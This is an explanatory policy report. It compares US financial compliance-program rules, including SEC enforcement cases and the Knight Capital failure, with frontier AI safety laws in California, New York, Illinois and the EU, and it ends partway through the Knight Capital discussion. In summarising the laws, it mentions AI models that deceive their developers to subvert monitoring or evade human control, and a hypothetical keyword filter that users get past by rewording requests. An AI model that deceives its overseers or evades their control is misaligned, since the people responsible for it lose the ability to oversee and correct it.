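# Principles-Based Compliance Programs as a Template for AI Developer Obligations

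## Laws that make firms write their own compliance rules

A compliance program is a firm's written policies and procedures for obeying the law, plus the people, systems and checks that carry them out. Many firms have one by choice, but since the 1980s US banking and securities law has required banks, brokers and investment advisers to write their own programs, fit them to their business, put someone in charge of them and periodically check that they work. Government inspectors examine the programs, and an agency can penalize a firm for a bad one, in some cases even if nobody at the firm has broken any other law.

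The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, extended this duty to investment advisers and mutual funds in 2003. It gave its reasons in its February 2003 proposal and December 2003 final release, both titled *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*.

### Rules, principles and duties to plan

A specific rule names the conduct the law requires. Mutual funds, for example, must fill each investor's order at the next price they calculate after receiving it, which is called forward pricing. An inspector can check compliance by comparing the order records with the time of each day's pricing.

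A general principle states an aim without specifying how to meet it. US investment advisers, for example, have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interest, and each adviser has to work out what that requires for a particular trade or fee.

A duty to plan applies before the firm does any business with a client. The firm must study its risks, write controls for them and keep reviewing them. The SEC's 2003 rule requires investment advisers to have written policies to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, but advisers choose what the policies contain.

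Scholars call a duty to plan "management-based regulation". In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based regulation governs how the firm acts by prescribing equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Management-based regulation governs how the firm plans. Their examples came from outside finance. In 1996, for instance, the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to find the points in their production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and monitor it. The department published guides but let the firms choose the limits.

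The financial mandates combine a duty to plan with a general principle, usually that the plan be "reasonably designed", so people also describe them as principles-based. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the trade-off between rules and principles. Specific rules give firms more certainty than principles do and cost less to enforce, but they adapt less well to change and encourage box-ticking. A duty to plan is partly an attempt to get the advantages of both. The legislator states the principle, and the firm turns it into specific rules for its own staff, which an inspector can then read and test.

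### Why a legislator would choose a duty to plan

Coglianese and Lazer reduced the choice to two considerations. If the government can measure the result cheaply, it can set a target and let firms choose how to meet it. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the method. When results are hard to measure and firms differ, neither approach works well. The case for making firms plan is strongest then, because they know more than the government does about their own risks and how to control them. Employees may also find their own organization's rules more reasonable than the government's, and firms can experiment.

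Coglianese and Lazer caution that all of this depends on the regulator being able to ensure that firms build the public goal into their plans and then carry the plans out. Otherwise, firms will probably not follow through on plans that cost them money. Some laws do not require firms to follow their plans. A Massachusetts statute, for example, requires firms to plan reductions in their use of toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans, which stay confidential.

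The case for having firms write their own compliance rules applies fairly well to finance. The SEC thought funds and advisers were "too varied in their operations" for a single list of required policies, since the same rule had to cover a financial planner working alone and a company running dozens of funds. Results are also hard to measure, because people who misuse client money or inside information try to hide it.

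The SEC also had too few inspectors. In early 2003 about 7,790 advisers and 5,030 funds were registered with it, with more than $21 trillion between them. In fiscal year 2002 its staff examined 1,570 advisers and 278 of the 966 fund complexes (groups of funds under common management). The SEC estimated that it could make a routine visit to each firm only once every five years, and that its staff would probably never grow as fast as the industry. Its examiners had therefore already stopped trying to check every transaction. Instead, they tested each firm's internal controls and treated weak controls as a sign of undetected violations.

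### From bank cash reports to investment advisers

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records and report large cash transactions so that investigators can trace criminal money. In the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, Congress directed the bank regulators to make banks adopt programs for complying with the 1970 act. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which then supervised about 8,300 state-chartered banks, gave them until April 27, 1987 to do so. Its rule required a written program, approved by the board and "reasonably designed to assure and monitor compliance", with internal controls, independent testing, a responsible individual and staff training. The FFIEC, the joint council of the federal bank regulators, still lists those four parts.

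An FDIC official explained the thinking to a House subcommittee that June in *Bank Secrecy Act Enforcement, Money Laundering and Criminal Activity* (Collier, 1987). Collier said that FDIC examiners spent a few weeks in a bank every two to three years, looked at a sample of transactions and visited a few branches, and that corrupt employees could conceal violations from them. Lacking the means to assure day-to-day compliance, examiners could still make sure, Collier said, that banks installed and operated their own controls. Congress later widened the duty. A 1992 statute let the Treasury set minimum standards for compliance programs, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made the programs mandatory for financial institutions, according to a proposal to rewrite the program rules by FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act.

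The Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988 extended this approach to the securities industry. Brokers and advisers must "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies reasonably designed, given the nature of their business, to prevent the misuse of important information that is not yet public. Under the bill that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (1988) sent to the full House, a court could fine a firm only if an employee had traded on inside information. The fine could be up to $1 million or three times the employee's profit, whichever was greater. One ground for it was that the firm had knowingly or recklessly neglected its policies and so helped the trade to happen.

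The SEC's 2003 rules went further by covering all of the securities laws (for advisers, all of the Advisers Act) and by making an inadequate program a violation in itself. The SEC wanted to be able to act on weak controls before clients lost money.

Rule 206(4)-7, the version for advisers, requires an adviser to write and carry out policies that are "reasonably designed" to keep the firm and the people it supervises from violating the Advisers Act or the SEC's rules under it. The adviser must name one individual to administer the policies, and at least once a year it must review whether they are adequate and whether the firm has put them into effect. Rule 38a-1, the version for funds, also requires the fund's board to approve the policies and find them reasonably designed.

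Neither rule lists the required policies, but the SEC named ten subjects it expected advisers to cover where relevant, including the allocation of trades between clients, employees' personal trading, the valuation of holdings and the safekeeping of client assets. A firm should first identify its conflicts of interest and other risks, then write policies to prevent violations, detect those that occur and correct them promptly.

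### The fund scandals of 2003

The SEC proposed these rules before the mutual fund scandals, though people often trace them to the scandals. The earliest scandal case cited in the final release dates from September 2003, seven months after the proposal. The scandals made the rules more urgent and changed some of their content.

The misconduct took two main forms. In late trading, a favored customer placed an order after the fund had set its daily price and still got that day's price, in breach of the forward-pricing rule. Market timing was rapid trading in and out of a fund, often to exploit a stale price. For example, a fund that holds Japanese shares may calculate its price hours after the Tokyo market closes. If important news breaks in between, a quick trader can profit at the expense of the fund's long-term investors. By December the SEC had brought ten enforcement actions. In one case,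 it alleged that Invesco Funds Group, with its chief executive's approval, had made timing arrangements with more than sixty brokers, hedge funds and advisers without telling the funds' independent directors.

Written policies alone would not have stopped much of this. Many funds already described a market timing policy in their prospectuses, and compliance staff at some of them had noticed the timing and raised it. The SEC found that executives overruled them because the traders brought other business to the firm. The staff may also have had no way to reach the board. The final rule for funds therefore focuses on the chief compliance officer. This officer reports directly to the board, can be removed only by the board, and meets the independent directors at least once a year without managers present. Fund and adviser personnel may not coerce or mislead the officer. Rule 206(4)-7 gives an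 adviser's own compliance officer none of these protections. The SEC said that this officer should be senior enough to make others comply, but the rule itself does not require this.

### What commenters objected to

The SEC received 46 letters and one telephone call on the proposal. Peirce (2003), an SEC staff lawyer who summarized them, counted twenty commenters in favor of compulsory written policies and eleven against. Five small advisers said the rule would burden them without protecting investors any better. Another doubted that written policies would deter an adviser inclined to break the law. The SEC answered the small firms that, under the design standard, a firm with a simple business needs only simple policies.

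Five commenters objected to the word "prevent". They argued that no policy can prevent violations and that the rule should instead require policies that promote compliance. The SEC conceded that policies would not stop every violation but kept the word, reasoning that prevention should be a key aim.

The SEC had proposed the advisers' rule under its power to prohibit fraud. Eight commenters objected, some because a minor lapse in paperwork would then look like a serious offense. Financial Engines, an advisory firm, worried that a firm that tried to comply might face heavier sanctions than one that deliberately did not try. The SEC changed the wording so that a breach is "unlawful" rather than "fraudulent", and said that the change made no difference to the substance.

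The proposal had also raised the possibility of requiring reviews by outside experts. Fifteen commenters opposed the idea, ten of them citing the expense. Eight commenters said there was no evidence of widespread compliance problems in the industry to justify this or the other private-sector measures under discussion. The comment period closed in April 2003, five months before the first scandal case. The SEC shelved the outside reviews but reserved the right to return to them if the new rules proved too weak.

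According to the summary, a trade association for advisers estimated that a firm would spend between $10,000 and $200,000 to develop its policies, depending on its size, but added that ready-made policies were on sale for less than $1,000. The SEC thought that small firms could sensibly start from a model and adapt it. The low price also points to a weakness of the whole approach, because a firm could buy the model, file it and carry on as before. It would then have a paper program, one that exists in documents but has little effect on what the firm does.

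### The common parts of a mandate

Mandates of this kind share five parts. The firm must put its policies in writing, so that employees can follow them and inspectors can test them. The program must meet a design standard, usually "reasonably designed", under which a violation does not by itself prove the program was bad. A named person is responsible for the program. The firm reviews it periodically, and the SEC's 2003 rules require that review to cover both adequacy (whether the program would work if people followed it) and implementation (whether they follow it). Finally, a regulator inspects the firm and can penalize it. Advisers must keep five years of policies and review records for the SEC's examiners, who generally treat what they collect as confidential. The FDIC's early powers included ordering a firm to correct a deficient program and imposing fines of up to $1,000 a day.

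Three other securities mandates have the same basic structure. The supervision rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) govern how US brokers oversee their staff. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC's oversight. The SEC's 2010 market access rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, covers the computer systems of exchanges, clearing agencies and other institutions that the markets depend on.

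| Mandate | Written policies | What the design must achieve | Responsible officer | Periodic review | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule 206(4)-7 (advisers) | Yes | Prevent violations of the Advisers Act | Chief compliance officer | Annual | SEC |
| SEC rule 38a-1 (funds) | Yes, with board approval | Prevent violations of the federal securities laws | Chief compliance officer, who answers to the board | Annual, with a written report to the board | SEC |
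| FINRA rules 3110, 3120 and 3130 (brokers) | Yes | Achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA rules | Chief compliance officer and designated supervisors | Annual, with a chief executive's certification | FINRA and SEC |
| Market access rule (brokers) | Yes | Manage the financial, regulatory and other risks of market access | None named, but the chief executive certifies | Annual | SEC and FINRA |
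| Regulation SCI (exchanges and similar) | Yes | Keep systems sound enough to maintain fair and orderly markets | Staff whom the firm designates for each system | Annual, by objective personnel | SEC |
| Bank program rule | Yes, with board approval | Assure and monitor compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act | One or more designated individuals | Independent testing, with no interval in the rule (FDIC guidelines of 1987: at least annual) | The bank's federal regulator |

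The mandates differ most in what the program must achieve. For advisers, funds, brokers' supervision and banks, the program is meant to ensure compliance with other laws, so an inspector who doubts the program can look for breaches of those laws. The market access rule and Regulation SCI are meant to limit risks and keep systems reliable, so the firm and its inspector have to judge how much control is enough.

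AI laws now apply much of this approach to the largest developers, requiring them to write, publish and follow a safety framework and review it each year. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with high-level principles under close oversight, partly because they assumed that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. Financial regulators have made such assessments since 1987.

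## What frontier AI laws require developers to write, follow and review

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to write their own safety policies. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) takes effect in stages starting that day. In the EU, a code of practice sets out how a developer can meet its obligations under the 2024 AI Act.

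The state laws call such a policy a frontier AI framework and define it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The leading developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges this but finds that not all developers gave the public consistent and sufficient information. The three laws make publication compulsory and let the state penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. None requires the framework to be good enough to control the risk. The EU code does, although the developer has considerable influence over what counts as good enough.

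### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the statutory text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Four of them concern the danger from the models:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
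- the safeguards the developer applies on the basis of its assessments
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the risks of in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The other six are the standards and industry practices the developer draws on, its use of outside assessors, its security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its response to incidents, its internal governance, and its procedure for updating the framework.

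A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under the definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the model contributes in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

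The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

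The developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk, or a death or injury that results from stolen weights or from the developer losing control of a model. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the deception can count before any harm occurs, so a developer that discovers a weak safeguard usually has nothing to report.

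The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, or fails to follow that framework. Smaller frontier developers share some of the duties, including incident reporting, but don't face these penalties.

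### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature originally went further than California's. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act replaced that text with language that closely follows SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a wider shift in state bills at the time from liability toward transparency. It attributed the shift partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

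The RAISE Act lists the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an office for this work inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. Every two years, large developers must send the office a statement listing their ownership and contacts. They must also share the cost of running the office.

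The office can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring developers to report and publish more. The act's examples include having developers send their frameworks to the office, which the act does not itself require. Rules like this could make frameworks more informative, but the office probably could not use them to set a minimum level of safety, because all the examples concern information.

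Illinois copied California's wording for the framework but added an annual outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the significant step beyond the other two laws. Disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start in 2027, and the framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three state laws similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard.

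Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, if necessary on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

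The audit checks whether the developer complied with the section of the act that contains the framework duties. That section requires the developer to follow its framework, so the auditor must compare the framework with what the company did. But the section does not require strong safeguards, so an auditor who thinks they are too weak has no standard in the act for judging them. The closest the audit comes to judging their strength is the assessment of internal controls, which mainly concerns whether the company can be relied on to carry out its policies.

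Legislators in the other two states also considered requiring outside evaluations. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but removed the requirement before the final text. The RAISE Act originally included such a requirement, which legislators removed after fierce opposition. In both states, developers now only have to disclose how much they use outside evaluators.

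### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the duties, can grant waivers.

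Signing the code is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and it can expect more requests for information.

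The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework that sets out how they will "ensure the systemic risks stemming from their models are acceptable". Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the risks, analyze each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Under Commitment 4 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the decision whether to go ahead with a model depends on the outcome.

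The framework must contain the signatory's criteria for accepting a risk and the reasons for them. It divides risks into tiers, describes the safeguards each tier would need, estimates when the company will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any so far, and names who is responsible for what.

Signatories must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that it no longer works or that they are not following it. The assessment covers whether the measures suit the risks now and over the coming year (adequacy) and whether the company has followed the framework (adherence). The SEC's 2003 rules require investment advisers and mutual funds to make almost the same two checks.

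Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must report the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, which the three states do not require. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate a new model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

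The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, request access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation regardless of the company's size. The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only if these are not enough.

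| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations |
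| Review | Yearly, by the developer | Yearly, by the developer | Yearly, by the developer, plus an outside audit of compliance | Every 12 months or sooner, covering adequacy and adherence |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | AI Office |
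| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |
| What the framework must achieve | No stated result | No stated result | No stated result | Acceptable systemic risk |

### Following a policy and having an adequate one

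The SEC's rule for advisers would read much like SB 53 if it lacked the words "reasonably designed". Advisers would have to write and carry out policies, but an examiner could not object to the policies themselves.

The state laws include adequacy in the list of subjects a developer must address. The developer must describe how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model. It must therefore have and follow a procedure for considering whether mitigations are adequate, but the laws do not require it to reach a sound answer. They also do not specify that the yearly review must consider adequacy.

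An attorney general would still have some arguments against a framework that has little substance. A document that leaves out one of the ten subjects is not a "compliant document". One with no real protocols for reducing risk might not meet the definition of a framework, and in New York a vague one might fail the requirement of detail. The ban on misleading statements matters more, because a developer can be penalized for describing a safeguard as effective without a reasonable basis. But none of these arguments apply to a developer that describes a weak safeguard accurately and then uses it.

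Under the state laws, a developer that promises a lot and falls slightly short is in violation, even if its models are much safer than those of a developer that complies by promising little. This gives company lawyers a reason to take firm commitments out of the framework. A developer can also weaken a commitment that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days and complies with the version in force.

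Other pressures discourage weak frameworks. Frameworks are public, so journalists, customers, competitors and the company's own staff can compare them and notice when one gets weaker, whereas investment advisers' policies are mostly seen only by the firm and its examiners. The EU code may also help, because if a developer publishes in California the same framework it wrote to meet the EU's standard, California can penalize it for breaking the stricter commitments.

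Lawmakers deliberately left out a standard, and some analysts defend that choice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, says that governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. It lets companies design their own practices and relies on the government to verify their claims about them. California has yet to settle how detailed the frameworks must be.

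This is a good argument against prescribing particular safeguards in 2025, but a weaker one against a general standard such as "reasonably designed", which doesn't prescribe any. Verification also works only if the developer has made claims that the state can check, and a developer can avoid that by claiming little.

The EU code has a standard but gives no figure for acceptable risk. Each signatory sets its own criteria, which could be lenient, but must justify them to the AI Office. According to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The AI Office could therefore decide that a company has applied its own criteria faithfully and still left too much risk. The three American laws give no state official an equivalent power.

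### One weak safeguard under three standards

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. For models at this threshold, the developer's framework calls for only one safeguard, a filter that blocks any request containing a word from a fixed list, and one test, in which staff ask the model 200 direct questions. The filter blocks all 200. Anyone who works on AI security would expect users to get past such a filter by rewording their questions, but the framework does not require the developer to test for that. The developer publishes the framework, states accurately that it tested only direct questions, and releases the model.

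The company has probably complied with SB 53. It defined a threshold, described a safeguard and a test, used both, and told the truth about them. It would have violated the law if it had skipped the test or announced that the filter stops determined users. If someone later used the model in an attack that killed many people, the company would have to report this within 15 days, but SB 53 would not penalize it for the deaths. Injured people might still sue under other laws. Because New York requires detail, the weakness might be exposed earlier there. In Illinois, an auditor in 2028 could properly report that the company had substantially complied.

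If a competitor had promised in its framework to block 99 percent of reworded requests but blocked only 97 percent, it would have violated the framework and could owe up to $1 million.

Under the EU code, the first company would have trouble before the release. A fixed list of words is not a state-of-the-art safeguard against this risk, and independent evaluators would very likely try rewording their prompts. Once they succeeded, the company would have to include that result in its risk estimate. If the risk was then unacceptable by its own criteria, it would have to add safeguards and reassess the model. If its criteria were so loose that the filter passed, the AI Office could test the model and order the company to do more. The outcome would then depend on how quickly the office noticed and how firmly it acted.

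Suppose instead that an American law required a "reasonably designed" framework, and a regulator enforced it as the SEC enforces its rule for advisers. The regulator could then act on the filter before anyone had misused the model. The company would reply that no filter stops everyone, and the standard does allow for the occasional ingenious user who gets past one. But a filter that fails against ordinary rewording would be much harder to defend when the foreseeable harm is mass death.

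Before that could happen, legislators would have to decide what a framework should be reasonably designed to do. An examiner can measure an adviser's policies against the Advisers Act, but AI law has few comparable rules. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that on November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and emergency shutdown powers. Without such standards, a law could require frameworks to be reasonably designed to reduce catastrophic risk, but the regulator would have to decide how much reduction is enough.

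## How regulators decide whether a program is "reasonably designed"

Neither Congress nor the SEC has given "reasonably designed" a general definition. The SEC applies the phrase firm by firm and explains its reasoning mainly when it penalizes someone. It has no official checklist, but its orders tend to work through the same questions:

1. What risks did the firm's business create?
2. Did the firm's written policies deal with those risks?
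3. Were the policies specific enough for staff to know what to do?
4. Did staff carry them out, and can the firm show that they did?
5. What did the firm do when it saw warning signs?

The answer to the first question sets the standard for the other four. A policy that suits a firm buying only shares in large companies may be inadequate for one that also lends to troubled companies and learns confidential information about them. A bad answer to any one of the other four questions can be enough for a violation.

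### Penalties without insider trading

The SEC has penalized several advisers for having inadequate programs, without accusing them of misusing any inside information. These standalone violations fall under section 204A of the Advisers Act, the part of the 1988 insider trading statute that applies to advisers.

Marathon Asset Management, a New York firm with over $25 billion under management, invests in the debt of struggling companies. Several times a year it joins an ad hoc creditors' committee, a group of large lenders that explores a deal with such a company before any formal bankruptcy. In 2020 it joined one for a foreign company hurt by the pandemic. The committee hired a financial adviser, which signed a confidentiality agreement with the company in October and began receiving its private information. Marathon delayed signing its own agreement so that it could keep trading. Its analysts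 often called and emailed the adviser, and also discussed strategy with the Marathon trader who dealt in the company's debt. Between September and November 5, when Marathon signed and stopped trading, it added €94 million of the company's bonds to its holdings.

One of Marathon's policies on inside information, dated November 2020, gave service on a creditors' committee as an example of how employees might obtain such information. But the SEC found in *In the Matter of Marathon Asset Management, L.P.* (2024) that the firm had no procedure for that situation. Marathon did not require anyone to find out how a committee's adviser handled private information or to get the adviser's written assurance about it. The firm paid $1.5 million. The SEC did not accuse it of using any information improperly, as Bloomberg's *Marathon Asset to Pay $1.5 Million Over Internal Policy Lapse* (2024) noted. A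 footnote to the order states that the law does not require the SEC to find an underlying violation.

Ares Management had a more specific policy. In 2016 it invested several hundred million dollars of client money in a listed company and appointed a senior member of its deal team to the company's board. It then bought more than a million of the company's shares on the public market, about 17 percent of those available. Ares's procedures required compliance staff to approve each purchase in advance. The staff were supposed to confirm that the company's directors were free to trade at the time and to ask the Ares employee on the board about inside information.

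Ares paid $1 million in *In the Matter of Ares Management LLC* (SEC, 2020). The SEC objected that the procedures left compliance staff to decide whom else to ask and how thoroughly, although the director regularly shared what he learned with the rest of the deal team. Employees who were asked had to judge for themselves whether their information was important enough to count. The staff's records were also too patchy to show whether they had asked at all about some trades.

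Sound Point Capital Management trades collateralized loan obligations, which are pools of company loans, and its lending business gave it private information about some of the borrowers. The firm began reviewing trades for this problem in July 2019 but did not put the reviews into a written policy until July 2022. It had no written policy on pools run by other managers until June 2024, according to *Why A Rare SEC Dismissal May Not Reflect A New Approach* (Dean and Burton, 2025). The law firm Cozen O'Connor, in *SEC Asserts Enforcement Authority for Inadequate 204A Policies and Procedures* (2024), took the case as a warning that a general insider trading policy is not enough.

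In such cases the SEC has to show a risk and a gap in the firm's controls, but not that information leaked or that anyone meant to break the law. The orders call the violations willful, which here means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew this broke a rule. The approach had support from both parties at the time. The commissioners approved the Marathon settlement 5 to 0 and the Sound Point settlement 4 to 1.

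### How prosecutors judge a program

When an employee commits a crime at work, US law often allows prosecutors to charge the company too. The Justice Department considers the quality of the company's compliance program when deciding whether to do so and on what terms. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors three questions: is the program well designed, does the company apply it "earnestly and in good faith", with enough resources and authority for it to function, and does it work in practice?

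The federal sentencing guidelines allow a lower fine for a convicted company with an effective compliance program, and they set minimum criteria for such a program. The company must assess its risks periodically and have standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime. Its board must understand and oversee the program, and someone senior must be responsible for it. The company must keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of authority, train its staff, audit the program and give employees a confidential way to report concerns. It must also use incentives and discipline to enforce the program, and respond properly when it discovers an offense. A failure to prevent the crime does not by itself make the program ineffective.

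These criteria overlap heavily with the SEC's, but a prosecutor usually starts from a past crime and treats a good program as a reason for leniency. An SEC examiner can ask about the program when nothing has gone wrong, and can treat a bad one as a violation. Prosecutors also consider the program both as it stood at the time of the offense and as it stands when they decide on charges, so a company can earn credit by repairing it in between. The SEC took Marathon's repairs into account when it agreed to settle, but the repairs did not undo the violation.

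Prosecutors ask directly about a compliance program's money and authority, which rule 206(4)-7 does not mention. Their test is therefore better at catching a program that exists only on paper, since a firm can have excellent policies but a compliance officer nobody listens to. The Justice Department has kept this approach under the current administration. Its March 2026 policy still expects companies to find the root causes of misconduct and to have effective programs based on their risks, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

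### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The market access rule, which took effect in stages from July 14, 2011, imposes a general duty to manage risk and also names some of the controls a broker needs. These controls must be able to block orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition.

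Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new program for retail orders on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The SEC (2013), in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traced the failure that followed to choices Knight had made up to nine years earlier.

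Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if activated. The new code in 2012 was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it.

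Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed that the old code was still on that server.

On August 1, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that referred to the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth processed 212 customer orders by sending out millions of small ones. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks,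 the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Senior staff saw a large position building up at the market open in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Staff had to watch the firm's main monitoring tool because it produced no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

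Knight lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight merged with a competitor the following July.

Knight did have controls, and the SEC went through them one by one. The table sets out its main findings.

| Risk | What Knight had | What the SEC found missing |
|---|---|---|
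| Erroneous orders | Checks on orders before they reached the router, and a price limit that did not apply to the 212 orders | A comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Too much exposure | Position limits for some trading groups, and a tool that showed trades after they happened | Automatic blocking of new orders once the firm as a whole reached a capital limit |
| Faulty software releases | Written procedures in other parts of the firm | Written procedures and a second reviewer for the router |
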